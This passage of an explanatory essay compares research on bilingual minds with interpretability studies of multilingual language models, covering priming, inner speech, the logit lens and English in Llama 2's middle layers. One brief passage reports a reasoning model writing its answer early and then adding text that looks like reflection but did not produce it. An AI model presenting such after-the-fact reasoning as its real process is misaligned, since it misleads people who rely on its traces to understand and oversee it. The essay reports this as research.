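# What research on bilingual people can teach about the hidden languages of multilingual models

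## Background: two languages in one mind and many in one model

Bilingual people use two languages with one mind, and multilingual language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle dozens of languages with one network. When a person or a model works in one language, is another language idle, active in the background, or even a stage through which all understanding has to pass? Psychologists have studied this question in people since the early 1950s, but research on models is much more recent. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, knew of no earlier experiment on the question in models, although people were already making confident claims about it. They cite a 2023 claim that the machine thinks in English and translates the conversation into Estonian only at the last moment.

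Psycholinguists call a person's first language L1 and a language learned later L2. The labels record the order of learning, not strength, and the textbook chapter *Bilingualism* points out that the second language can become the main one in daily life. Llama 2, a family of Meta models that Wendler and colleagues studied, learned its languages together from one large collection of text, so English had priority by quantity rather than order. English made up 89.7% of the collection, compared with 0.17% for German and 0.13% for Chinese. Even the Chinese share came to 2.6 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model divides text.

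### Weinreich's three arrangements

In 1953 the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways in which a bilingual person might connect words to meanings. *Conceptual Representation in the Bilingual Lexicon and Second Language Vocabulary Learning* (Pavlenko, 2009) repeats his example of the English word "book" and its Russian translation "kniga". In a coordinate arrangement, the two words lead to separate concepts, an English idea of a book and a Russian one. In a compound arrangement, both words lead to the same concept. In a subordinate arrangement, a speaker whose first language is English gets from "kniga" to the concept only through the word "book".

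The subordinate arrangement resembles the idea that a model translates into English internally. English takes the place of the L1, and the French word "fleur" must be converted to the English word "flower" before its meaning is available. A compound model would instead map "fleur" and "flower" to one internal state that belongs to neither language. The two arrangements are hard to tell apart from their outputs, since both could give the same correct answers in French.

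Fluency in a second language does not show which arrangement a speaker has. Weinreich associated the subordinate arrangement mainly with learners, but de Groot and Barry (1992), in *The multilingual community*, point out that he also considered fluent speakers who still interpret every word of their second language through the first. They stress that in his account the arrangement can differ from word to word within one person, a point many later researchers ignored. Someone might hold "kniga" in a compound arrangement and a word from last week's lesson in a subordinate one, so an average over many words could fail to describe any of them.

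Weinreich's scheme no longer dominates the field, and Pavlenko gives a reason to use it with care. The pair "book" and "kniga" fits the compound case best, because English and Russian speakers use the two words for the same objects. Many pairs match less well, such as English "cup" and Spanish "taza", which cover slightly different sets of things. Two languages therefore often share a concept only to some degree.

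Weinreich also did not explicitly distinguish a word's form (its spelling or sound) from the concept it expresses, a distinction later researchers had to make. French and Jacquet (2004), in *Understanding bilingual memory*, recount how early experiments on word association, recall and interference between languages gave contradictory results about whether bilingual people had one store of words or two. The results conflicted partly because "store" could mean a store of forms or a store of meanings. Most researchers came to treat concepts as common to both languages. Whether the forms are stored in one mental lexicon (a person's store of words) or two is a separate dispute, and much of the evidence comes from words that look alike in both languages.

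### How psychologists measure a bilingual person

The simplest measure is reaction time. In a lexical decision task, a participant sees a string of letters and presses a key to show whether it is a word. In other tasks, the participant names a picture, reads a word aloud or translates it. Researchers compare average times between conditions and usually treat faster responses as a sign of a stronger connection.

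Pavlenko accepts that inference but objects to inferring a shared meaning from a strong connection. A beginner may translate a word slowly because the L2 word is new, even if its meaning is identical in both languages. After years of using two words together, a professional interpreter may translate quickly between them even though their meanings only partly match. Speed also depends on how similar the words' forms are and on which language the person has just been using.

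In a priming experiment, the participant first sees one word, the prime, and then responds to another, the target. People usually respond faster to "flower" after "garden" than after an unrelated word such as "engine". The standard explanation is spreading activation: the prime activates its concept, and the activation spreads along links to related concepts, so people respond faster to a target that expresses one of them. Bilingual experiments put the prime and target in different languages. If French "jardin" speeds up responses to English "flower" as much as "garden" does, the natural conclusion is that both words lead to the same concept.

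But participants' strategies, rather than spreading activation, could explain the priming. A participant who sees "jardin" may start to expect words about plants, or may notice after reading both words that they are related and so answer more quickly. De Groot and Barry describe two studies that tried to exclude these strategies and reached opposite conclusions. In one, Tzelgov and Eben-Ezra tested Hebrew–English bilinguals. They showed most targets in the same language as the prime, so that participants wouldn't expect a change of language, and in some trials they left too little time for expectations to form. They also had participants read targets aloud, a task in which noticing a relation afterwards was thought to help little. Priming between the languages still occurred, and they concluded that translations share a concept.

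Keatley and de Gelder tested Dutch–French bilinguals with targets that appeared only 200 milliseconds after the prime, and in some conditions made them answer before a deadline. Under the deadline, related words in different languages no longer primed each other, but related words in the same language still did. Keatley and de Gelder concluded that the two languages represent meanings separately, but softened the claim because a word still primed its own translation. De Groot and Barry thought that both teams might be right, about different people or different words. They also suggested adding a deadline to the reading-aloud experiment, which could have distinguished between the two accounts.

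As another precaution, experimenters can mask the prime, showing it so briefly, with other material covering it, that participants cannot identify it and so have little chance to use it deliberately. Even then, the size of the effect depends on the task. *Cross-language phonological activation in bilingual visual word recognition*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which the sound of a word in one language primes a word in the other, reports an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations in lexical decision and 0.78 in naming. The naming estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 1.28.

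Researchers can measure brain potentials without asking participants to press a key. Electrodes on the scalp record small voltage changes while a person reads or listens, and researchers average the recordings over many trials to isolate the response to a word. The best-known component for studying meaning is the N400, a negative wave that begins about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at around 400 milliseconds. According to the review *Time is of the Essence*, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard found it by accident while looking for a different brain response. Their participants read sentences one word at a time, and a quarter of the sentences ended strangely, such as one about taking coffee with cream and dog.

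Most words produce some N400, so researchers measure the N400 effect, which is the difference in the wave's size between two conditions. In an example from *Category Mistakes Electrified*, someone spreads warm bread with butter or with socks, and "socks" produces the larger wave. Printing a word in an unusually large font typically does not enlarge the wave, which ties the effect to meaning more than to surprise in general. In priming experiments, a target that fits the prime produces a smaller N400 than one that does not, so researchers can detect a relation between two words even when reaction times show no difference.

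### From text to hidden states to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a series of layers. Suppose that a model receives the French words "La rose est une" ("The rose is a") and has to predict what follows. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a learned table. Each layer then updates every list, drawing on the lists for that token and the tokens before it. The list for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state. Wendler and colleagues write the update, in slightly different notation, as

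h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

where h(i, j) is the hidden state for token i after layer j, and f_j is the calculation that layer j performs. Each layer adds something to the state and passes the sum on. In the largest Llama 2 model there are 80 layers, and every hidden state has 8,192 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token, "une", by a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary (32,000 in Llama 2). This gives each vocabulary token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model predicts correctly, "fleur" gets a high probability. Nothing in this procedure requires the hidden states in the intermediate layers to be in French, or in any language.

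### Reading and changing a model's hidden states

The logit lens works because hidden states have the same length at every layer. A researcher takes the state for "une" from, say, the middle of the model and applies the model's final step to it, skipping the remaining layers. If "flower" scores higher than "fleur", then English is the latent language at that layer by this test. Wendler and colleagues used the method to find English words in the middle layers of Llama 2. However, the lens shows only the part of the state that bears on the next token, and it can't show whether later layers use the English word.

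Activation patching tests for such use by intervening. The researcher runs the model on the English words "A rose is a", which should continue with "flower", and saves a hidden state from the last token. The researcher then runs the model on the French words "Lyon est une", which should continue with "ville" ("city"), but partway through replaces the corresponding state with the saved one and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now predicts "fleur", the copied state carried the concept of a flower but did not determine the output language. If it predicts "flower", the copied state also carried the language. If it still predicts "ville", the state at that point did not determine the answer.

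In ablation, the researcher removes the contribution of some part of the network by setting its output to zero, or to its average value, and runs the model again. If the model then fails to complete "La rose est une" with "fleur" but still completes "A rose is a" with "flower", this suggests that the part mattered for French and not for the concept. The researcher also needs to compare this result with the effect of removing an equally large part at random, because that might damage the French too.

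A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a hidden state into components. Researchers train it to rebuild each state as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is one of the patterns, which researchers call features, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any one time. One feature might be active for both "fleur" and "flower", and another for French text on any subject. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, so a label such as "French" is an interpretation that further tests can overturn.

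Surprisal needs only the model's output. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ p

If the model gives "fleur" a probability of one in eight after "La rose est une", the surprisal is 3 bits. If it gives "voiture" ("car") a probability of one in 1,024, the surprisal is 10 bits. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly, so researchers can use surprisal to compare a model's predictions with human reading times on the same sentences.

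### Two kinds of subject

Psychologists can measure what happens inside a person only indirectly. A reaction time reduces a long process to one number, and a voltage at the scalp combines the activity of a great many cells. Experimenters also cannot return a participant to the moment before a trial, or copy a person's state on reading "flower" into the same person reading about Lyon. Researchers can routinely read a model's hidden states directly, rerun it from the same starting point and copy states between runs, provided that they have its parameters, the learned numbers that define it. Companies keep the parameters of many widely used models private, so outsiders cannot use these methods on them. Even with access, a researcher can print all 8,192 numbers for "une" and still not know whether they represent French, English or no language at all.

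A person, on the other hand, can say which language their own thoughts were in, though such reports can be wrong. Pavlenko suggests that Dutch–French bilinguals might judge Dutch "kom" and French "bol", both roughly "bowl", to be near-perfect translations, yet use both "bol" and "plat" in French for real dishes that Dutch calls "kom". A model can also produce a sentence about which language it works in, but it learned to write such sentences from text by people, and only comparing the sentence with the model's hidden states can show whether it is true.

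## Which language bilinguals say they think in, and the language of models' written reasoning

A bilingual person who says "I think in English" could mean at least three things. They may talk silently to themselves in English. English words may be active in their mind, whether or not they notice them. Or English may have shaped their concepts, so that they sort crockery by the English "cup" and not the Spanish "taza". These three need not occur together. A Spaniard who has lived in London for years might plan the day silently in English while the Spanish words for the same errands are also active, and might still sort dishes by the Spanish categories.

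People can report on their inner speech, which *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) defines as the experience of language without audible articulation. They can't report on words that are active outside their awareness, and they may never notice how a language has shaped their concepts, so researchers study these with other methods, such as priming and naming tasks. Reasoning models are language models that write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. The trace seems to be an equivalent of inner speech. Anyone can see which language it is in, but it is harder to know whether the processing behind it is in the same language. Psychologists have long disagreed about the human version of this question.

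### Does inner speech do any of the thinking?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thought has its own format, a "language of thought" also called mentalese. Its symbols combine by rules, as words do in a sentence, but they belong to no spoken language. One argument for this view is that babies and animals appear to reason without a spoken language, and that a child needs some way to represent dogs before learning the word "dog". If Fodor was right, a Russian speaker and an English speaker who both believe it is raining have the same kind of mental sentence, and inner speech only puts it into words.

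Endicott (2024), in *Inner speech and the body error theory*, distinguishes the content of a mental representation from its format. The brain may represent the sound of an English sentence in a code that has nothing English about it, just as separate pixels can depict an unbroken line. So someone who hears English in their head can be right about the experience but know nothing about the format of the underlying processing.

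The psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave inner speech a larger role. In his account, as Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe it, children first use language with other people, then talk aloud to themselves during a task (private speech), and finally talk to themselves silently. A child who once needed a parent to suggest starting a jigsaw with the corners learns to give herself the same instruction. Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015), in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, list several similar later proposals. These range from modest claims that inner speech helps people switch between tasks to the strongest claim, that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech.

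Vygotsky also believed that speech changes as it becomes internal. It leaves out whatever the thinker already knows, and its words take on private associations, so "interview" might stand for an appointment, the dread of it and the need to prepare. In its most condensed form, inner speech comes close to thinking in meanings, with almost no words. A bilingual person's thought in that form may contain too few words to belong clearly to either language.

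Fodor's followers can accept that silent words help people remember and plan. The sharper disagreement is about whether a person can store a piece of knowledge in the words of one language, which would make it harder to recall when using the other. Experiments can test this, but most research on bilingual inner speech has relied on self-reports.

### What bilingual people report

In questionnaires and interviews, people report more inner speech in a second language the better they know it and the more they use it. Its function also tends to change. A beginner might silently repeat a new word or rehearse a question before asking it in a shop, and only later use the language to plan a week or argue with themselves. In *Inner Speech*, a book about second-language learners, Guerrero (2005) treats silent self-directed speech as the main instrument of verbal thought. On that view, learners at the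 later stage would have gained a new way of thinking as well as talking.

The language of bilinguals' inner speech is related to their social life as well as their proficiency. Hammer (2019), in *Bilingual cogito*, surveyed 149 highly educated Polish–English bilinguals in the UK and interviewed 14 of them. Those who had adapted more to British life and moved mainly among English speakers used more English in their inner speech. It is unclear which causes which. Having English-speaking friends gives people English conversations to replay in their heads, but people who already talk to themselves in English may also find it easier to make such friends.

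The language bilinguals think in can also change with the topic. Leung and Dewaele (2023) used an eight-item scale to measure academic and general inner speech separately in 425 Chinese students at UK universities. If a student revises chemistry in English and worries about her parents in Chinese, she can't accurately answer a single question about which language she thinks in.

Multilingual people tend to prefer the languages of their childhood for strong emotions. According to *Comparing the language(s) of private thoughts and talking therapy*, Dewaele asked 300 people who each spoke five languages about expressing deep feelings and found this preference. He found a similar pattern in 386 people who knew their first and second languages equally well and used them equally often, which suggests that the preference is not only due to a weaker command of later languages. Telling someone about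 a feeling differs from having it in inner speech, but multilingual people also report using later languages less for emotional inner speech than for inner speech in general.

People often keep counting in an early language too. Spelke and Tsivkin (2001), in *Language and number*, describe people who moved to another country, came to speak and even dream in its language, and lost some fluency in their old one, but still added up a bill in the language in which they were first taught arithmetic.

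### Interrupting people at random

To give any of these answers, a person has to generalise over a long stretch of mental life. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, for studying single moments instead. *Comparing incomparables* (Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl, 2024) describes the procedure. A participant carries a beeper through ordinary days and, whenever it sounds, notes what they were experiencing just before. Interviewers usually question the participant about the notes within 24 hours. They then write descriptions of the experiences, correct one another's versions and sort the experiences into types.

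According to *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, Hurlburt's group distinguishes five common types of experience: inner speaking, inner seeing, feeling, sensory awareness and unsymbolised thinking. In unsymbolised thinking, a person has a definite thought, such as wondering whether the back door is locked, without any words or images. A bilingual participant who is asked what language such a thought was in has no language to report.

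Langland-Hassan and colleagues report inner speech in an average of 20% of sampled moments. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reports 26%, with a range from 0 to 75% between individuals. These figures depend heavily on the sampling method. An earlier study that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite found inner speech in about three quarters of samples.

In 2022, Hurlburt and colleagues found that two questionnaires gave much higher frequencies of inner speech than their own method did, and concluded that people overestimate their inner speech. Brinthaupt and colleagues reject the comparison. One questionnaire asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations. They compare this to asking how often people carry umbrellas on rainy days, which is a poor guide to how often they carry them in general. The other asks what portion of inner experience each of the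 five types takes up, and the average answers range from 35% to 69% per type, so they add up to far more than 100%. Brinthaupt and colleagues infer that respondents were not estimating proportions. But a single moment can contain both words and an image, so the proportions need not add up to 100%.

They also argue that sampling misses some inner speech, because participants mention what seems relevant to them and interviewers deliberately avoid asking directly whether words were present. The samples were also very small. With 12 participants, an observed correlation of zero between the two methods is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to +0.57.

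The smartphone study *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* found that the same people endorsed descriptions of inner speech more strongly in a general questionnaire than when asked at random moments. For some kinds of inner speech, such as talking to oneself as encouragement, the questionnaire did not predict their answers at those moments. Brinthaupt and colleagues, in their defence of the questionnaires, concede that neither measures how much of the time people talk to themselves. A bilingual person who says "I think in English" may be right about the language of her inner speech but be describing only a small part of her waking thoughts.

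*Spontaneous inner speech in multilinguals* used a phone app to prompt 49 women in Israel about their inner speech twice a day for two weeks. All were native speakers of Arabic who also knew Hebrew and English to varying degrees. The linguistic context at the time of the prompt affected the language of their inner speech. So a person's answer to "which language do you think in?" may depend partly on whom they have just been talking to.

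Sampled reports still rely on people describing their own thoughts, so some researchers use tasks that seem to require silent words. Langland-Hassan and colleagues showed people 40 pairs of pictures and asked them to judge, without speaking, whether the names rhymed, as "box" and "socks" do. Twelve healthy volunteers judged an average of 36.4 pairs correctly. Eleven people with aphasia, a language impairment that in their case followed a stroke, averaged 21.6, about what guessing would give. Yet when an experimenter read pairs of words aloud, the aphasia group judged nearly nine out of ten correctly. The task gives evidence about whether people can produce words silently, but not about how often they do so unprompted.

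### Number facts learned in one language

Spelke and Tsivkin tested whether knowledge stays tied to the language it was learned in, without asking anyone to describe their thoughts. Their first experiment had eight Russian–English bilingual students, who had started learning English at about 15 and had lived in the United States for nearly four years on average. The students practised one set of sums in Russian and another in English. All numbers appeared as words, so a student might have to add fifty-four and forty-eight and choose between "one hundred two" and "ninety-two". They also practised addition in base six or base eight, and estimated cube roots or logarithms by choosing the nearer of two whole numbers. After two training sessions in each language, they took a test in both.

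The students solved the practised exact sums faster in the language they had trained in, whether that was Russian or English. They made the practised estimates equally fast in both languages. A general habit of calculating in Russian can't explain the difference on exact sums, because they solved the sums practised in English faster in English.

Spelke and Tsivkin also tested another possible explanation, that practice in English had only made the students faster at reading English number words. The students practised some numbers in both languages, in different problems. If reading speed were the cause, they should have slowed down less on those numbers when they changed language. But they were no faster on them. In the untrained language, they took 2,840 milliseconds on problems with numbers they had practised in both languages, and 2,741 milliseconds on the others.

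Sums and cube roots differ in more than exactness, so the second experiment used the same addition problems in both conditions. Of eight new participants, half learned to choose the exact answer and half learned to choose the nearest multiple of ten. Only those who had learned exact answers were slower after a change of language. The results for multiplication were less clear. Participants made many errors, and they did worse after a change of language on both exact and approximate products.

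In the third experiment, another eight bilinguals studied an invented history lesson in one language and an invented geography lesson in the other. They might learn that a band of farmers met in a cave about 430 years ago. Later they recalled the number of years faster in the language of the lesson, but recalled the cave equally fast in both. They also recalled directions, times of day and small numbers such as "second" or "three-fourths" faster in the language of the lesson. Spelke and Tsivkin had not predicted this for the small numbers, because they expected people to represent small quantities without relying on language.

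These results count against the idea that people store everything they learn in a format independent of language, but they do not show that the facts existed only as Russian or English words. The participants still answered accurately in the other language, so they may have translated the question back into the language of the lesson or stored each fact both with words and without. A follower of Fodor could accept the second explanation and say that the fact is stored in mentalese, while a memory of the sentence helps people recall it faster.

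Each of these experiments had only eight participants, so replication matters. In 2025, Zhou, Qin and Roberts, in *Language and the Algebraic Mind*, trained 39 Chinese–English bilinguals on multiplication in one language and on an invented rule, A#B = A×B + A−B, in the other. On the English test, participants who had practised multiplication in English took 2.97 seconds per problem, and those who had practised in Chinese took 3.77. On the Chinese test, both groups took just under two seconds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the participants who practised in English had been translating the problems into Chinese. If so, they were calculating in Chinese even though their lessons were in English.

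Training language had no reliable effect on performance with the invented rule. However, the correct answer was always an unsolved formula such as "six × eight + six − eight", which participants could recognise from the order of its parts without treating the words as quantities. The task may therefore have tested pattern matching more than algebra.

Early schooling can have a lasting effect even in people fluent in both languages. Schools in Luxembourg teach mathematics in German for six years and then in French for seven. For *Weaker semantic priming effects with number words in the second language*, researchers showed adults from these schools a digit or a number word for 51 milliseconds and then a digit to read aloud. People usually read "5" faster after a near number such as 4 than after 2, a sign that they have registered the first number's quantity. Digits and German number words had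 this effect on the participants, but French number words had no clear effect, even when the participants were reading aloud in French.

### Choosing the language of a trace

By default, a reasoning model may write its trace in English whatever the language of the question, or mix languages. Researchers can choose the language by writing the first few words of the trace, because the model's predictions also draw on the text already there. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) inserted a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" directly after the marker that opens the trace. If the translation is in Hebrew, the model usually continues in Hebrew. Experimenters do something similar with people. Spelke and Tsivkin chatted with their participants in Russian before a Russian session, and Zhou and colleagues also had theirs browse news websites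 in the relevant language for three minutes.

Xu and Zhang kept the questions in English and used a second inserted phrase to bring the final answers back into English, so only the trace changed language. They asked each model 100 open-ended questions 15 times per trace language, and another program judged which of the 15 answers were essentially the same. Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers out of 15 with English traces. The average for the 14 other languages was 5.4, and Hebrew reached 6.2. When each of the 15 traces was in a different language, the figure rose to 6.6. Three other models also gave more varied answers on average with non-English traces, and answer quality, as scored by another model, fell by only one to two points out of 100.

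Xu and Zhang also averaged each model's hidden states over its traces in each language and measured the distance from the English average. The further a language was from English by this measure, the more varied the answers tended to be, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. They relate the experiment to the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, the idea that a language shapes how its speakers organise their concepts. On that interpretation, a model would use different concepts when reasoning in Hebrew.

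A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on much less Hebrew than English, so their Hebrew traces are less predictable and more varied. Randomness can produce variety. When Xu and Zhang raised the temperature, which makes word choice more random, English traces eventually became as varied as mixed-language traces at a lower temperature. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Hebrew traces made the answers more varied but lowered their quality from 95.8 to 89.2, which fits this explanation. But Occitan traces also made that model's answers more varied and hardly affected their quality, so weakness in the language may not be the only cause.

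Xu and Zhang also used multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. On a 0-to-100 scale of variety, Qwen3-8B scored 40 with English traces and 59 with a mixture of trace languages. Simply asking for novel answers raised the score to 52.7, and in the larger Qwen3-32B this worked better than mixing languages. The scale measures only how widely the answers spread. To show that a trace's language brings its own concepts, a study would need to find, for example, that Hebrew traces lead to answers that Hebrew speakers in particular tend to give.

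### Answers that form before the trace is finished

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models' reasoning traces somewhat as Hurlburt's beeper interrupts people, but they asked for an answer instead of a description. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had learned from the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and steered each trace into the language of its problem. After a model had written a full trace, they kept only the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, closed the trace there and made the model answer immediately.

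Suppose that a problem asks how many eggs remain from 12 boxes of six after five eggs break. If the model answers "67" when the trace has only restated the problem, it must have done the calculation in its hidden states (or remembered the answer). If the trace already contains "67", the model may simply copy it. Liu and colleagues combine the two considerations in a latent reasoning score:

score = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

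Here r is the fraction of the trace kept, a(r) is the share of problems the model answers correctly at that point, and g(r) is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible part of the trace. A model scores highly if it is often right before writing the answer down.

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.30 in Swahili. These scores are generous, because a trace counts as not containing the answer even when only a subtraction remains, as in "72 eggs, five broken". The results with no trace avoid this problem. The model answered about a fifth of the problems correctly on its first attempt in several languages, including English, French and Chinese.

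The model might have remembered these problems from its training data. To check, Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model could solve without written reasoning at least once in ten attempts, and changed one number in each, which was meant to change the answer. The largest model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. These figures overstate memorisation a little, since about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. When they paraphrased the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81% in English and 83% in Swahili. Memory seems to explain some of the early answers but not most of them.

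On problems from a much harder mathematics competition, the score in English fell to 0.06. The models could rarely answer these problems before the solution appeared in the trace, so the written steps mattered. Much stronger models now exist, and problems probably have to be harder before those models need written steps.

Liu and colleagues also tested Nemotron-32B, a model further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. On the school problems, it often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and then continued with what looked like further reflection. A reader of the complete trace could easily take the later text for part of how the model reached its answer.

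They applied the logit lens at every layer of the models and recorded how highly the correct answer ranked. Within each model, the answer's rank rose through the layers along a very similar curve in all 11 languages. This suggests that the models do the calculation in much the same way whatever the language of the trace. The result can't show that the calculation is in English, because the answer is a numeral, which is the same token in an English trace as in a Swahili one.

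Liu and colleagues compared hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. States from German, Chinese and Russian reasoning traces were closer to their English counterparts than states from Japanese or Telugu traces. The German states stayed close to English even on problems the model got wrong, so a shared correct answer was not the cause. The researchers conclude that the better-resourced languages follow a pathway centred on English.

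A pathway shared by all well-resourced languages, with no special role for English, could produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues compared each language with the average of the other non-English languages, but for German that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which probably lower it. German's similarity to French alone would be a fairer baseline. Activation patching could test whether the model depends on anything English in those states.

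### A trace compared with inner speech

Reasoning traces and inner speech are both incomplete records of the processing that accompanies them. Hurlburt's participants reported thoughts without words, and Liu and colleagues' models reached some answers without writing any steps. A trace is closer in form to a child's private speech than to an adult's inner speech, because it consists of full sentences that others can follow. Inner speech, as Vygotsky described it, is condensed and leaves out much of what a listener would need.

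The biggest difference is that researchers can edit the words of a model's trace but not those of a person's inner speech. Every word of a trace becomes input to the model's next prediction, so a researcher can delete a step, change a number or translate a sentence, run the model again from that point and see whether the answer changes. Inner speech also feeds back into thinking. In the working-memory theory that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, a sound-based store fades within a second or two unless silent repetition refreshes it.

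Experimenters can block inner speech, however. In a method called articulatory suppression, participants do a task while repeating something irrelevant aloud, such as the days of the week. In a separate condition, they tap a pattern with their fingers instead, which shows how much doing two things at once harms performance by itself. Removing a model's written reasoning is a similar intervention and needs a similar control, such as meaningless text of the same length. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could be due to the shorter text rather than the lost content.

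Spelke and Tsivkin's design would also work on models with few changes. Researchers could train a model on invented facts in Russian, some with exact numbers and some without, and then ask about them in English, using some of the number words in both languages. If the model retrieved the cave in either language but the 430 years only in Russian, its knowledge of the number would depend on the language of training. The language of the model's written reasoning could not establish this alone, because a Russian opening phrase is enough to make that reasoning Russian. Similarly, an English lesson was enough to make Zhou and colleagues' participants answer in English, though they may have multiplied in Chinese.

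## English words in the middle layers of Llama 2: how the answer depends on the test

The language of a reasoning trace is weak evidence about the language of the processing behind it, so researchers also examine hidden states. Wendler and colleagues found English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 even when the input and output were both in other languages. Later experiments on Llama 2 also found English there, but researchers using other probes on the same hidden states get different results. Psychologists met a similar problem in the 1980s, when different tests of the same bilingual people supported opposite conclusions about their memory.

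### Prompts with one right answer

The logit lens gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, but many tokens belong to more than one language. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in which the next word was obvious and belonged to a single language.

In the translation task, the model received four French words with their Chinese translations, and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", without a translation. The repetition task had the same layout, but each line gave a Chinese word twice, so the model only had to copy the last word. In the cloze task, the model filled a gap in a sentence, such as one about something found in gardens and often given as a gift.

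Chinese suited the experiment because it has no spaces between words and many of its words are single tokens. The researchers searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations were also single tokens, and used 139 of them, mostly nouns. They could then read the probability of each language directly from the lens at any layer:

P(Chinese) = P(next token = "花")

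P(English) = P(next token = "flower")

The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because the lens may favour some unrelated token. The researchers repeated the experiments with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that began with the same token as their English translation.

### Three phases in 80 layers

Wendler and colleagues describe three phases in the largest Llama 2 model as it translates into Chinese. They define the phases partly by entropy, which measures how widely the lens spreads probability across tokens. Entropy is zero bits if one token has all the probability and about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens have equal shares.

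They also measured what they call token energy, which is roughly how much of a hidden state matters for predicting the next token:

E(h)² = [average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t] / [average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens]

u_t is the vector (list of numbers) that the model's final step uses to score token t. The cosine between two vectors is 0 when they are at right angles. A state would have an energy of 100% if it were as close to the tokens as the tokens typically are to one another.

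| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Most probable language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

The two smaller models showed the same sequence of languages in the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither "花" nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and "花" overtook it only near the end. When the researchers plotted the paths of individual German-to-Chinese prompts on a two-dimensional map, the paths passed through a cluster of English words before reaching the Chinese ones, so the English phase was not only a product of averaging.

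The repetition task is a useful comparison because copying a word does not require translating it. For German, French and Russian words, the probability of the English equivalent still rose first, but the probability of Chinese words rose at the same time as that of their English equivalents or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need to process the prompt's meaning before it can identify the task as copying. They also suspect that tokenization affects the result, since all the Chinese words were single tokens but only 13% of the Russian ones were.

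### Concepts that lean towards English

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. They prefer this explanation to the one the three phases first suggest, Weinreich's subordinate arrangement, in which the model would convert "fleur" to "flower" and then to "花". Their proposal is more like his compound arrangement, except that the shared concept is closer to the English word.

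A small example shows how such a lean could produce an overwhelmingly English reading. Suppose that hidden states had only three numbers, for language, concept and everything else. Let the final step score "flower" with (1, 1, 0) and "花" with (−1, 1, 0), and let the hidden state be (2, 10, 30). To score a token, the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

score("flower") = 1×2 + 1×10 + 0×30 = 12

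score("花") = −1×2 + 1×10 + 0×30 = 8

The softmax function turns this difference of four into a ratio of e⁴, so "flower" is about 55 times as probable as "花". Yet the number for language is only 2, much smaller than the number for the concept, which both words share.

The third number, 30, could record that the answer should be in Chinese or hold a calculation that a later layer needs, but the logit lens would give the same two scores if it were zero. The lens can't detect any part of a hidden state that is at right angles to all the output token vectors. In the real model, those vectors span all 8,192 dimensions, so almost nothing is completely invisible to the lens, but they are concentrated in some directions much more than others. The low token energy in the middle layers indicates that much of the hidden state lies in directions the lens barely detects.

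Wendler and colleagues conclude that English may be a pivot in a semantic sense but not a lexical one. Their evidence for shared concepts is less direct than their evidence for English words. Low token energy shows that the states contain a lot besides a prediction of the next token, but it can't show that the rest is a concept common to several languages. To test that, researchers need an intervention such as activation patching.

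### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominated the training data, a model trained on another mix of languages should give a different result. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The first was Llama 2, whose training data was about 0.1% Japanese. The second, Swallow, is Llama 2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English. The third, LLM-jp, was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

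The researchers used 166 words with translations in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Many of the words were longer than one token. For these, the researchers read the first token's probability at a given layer, added that token to the prompt, read the next token's probability at the same layer, and multiplied the probabilities. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the researchers chose words that are written differently in the two languages.

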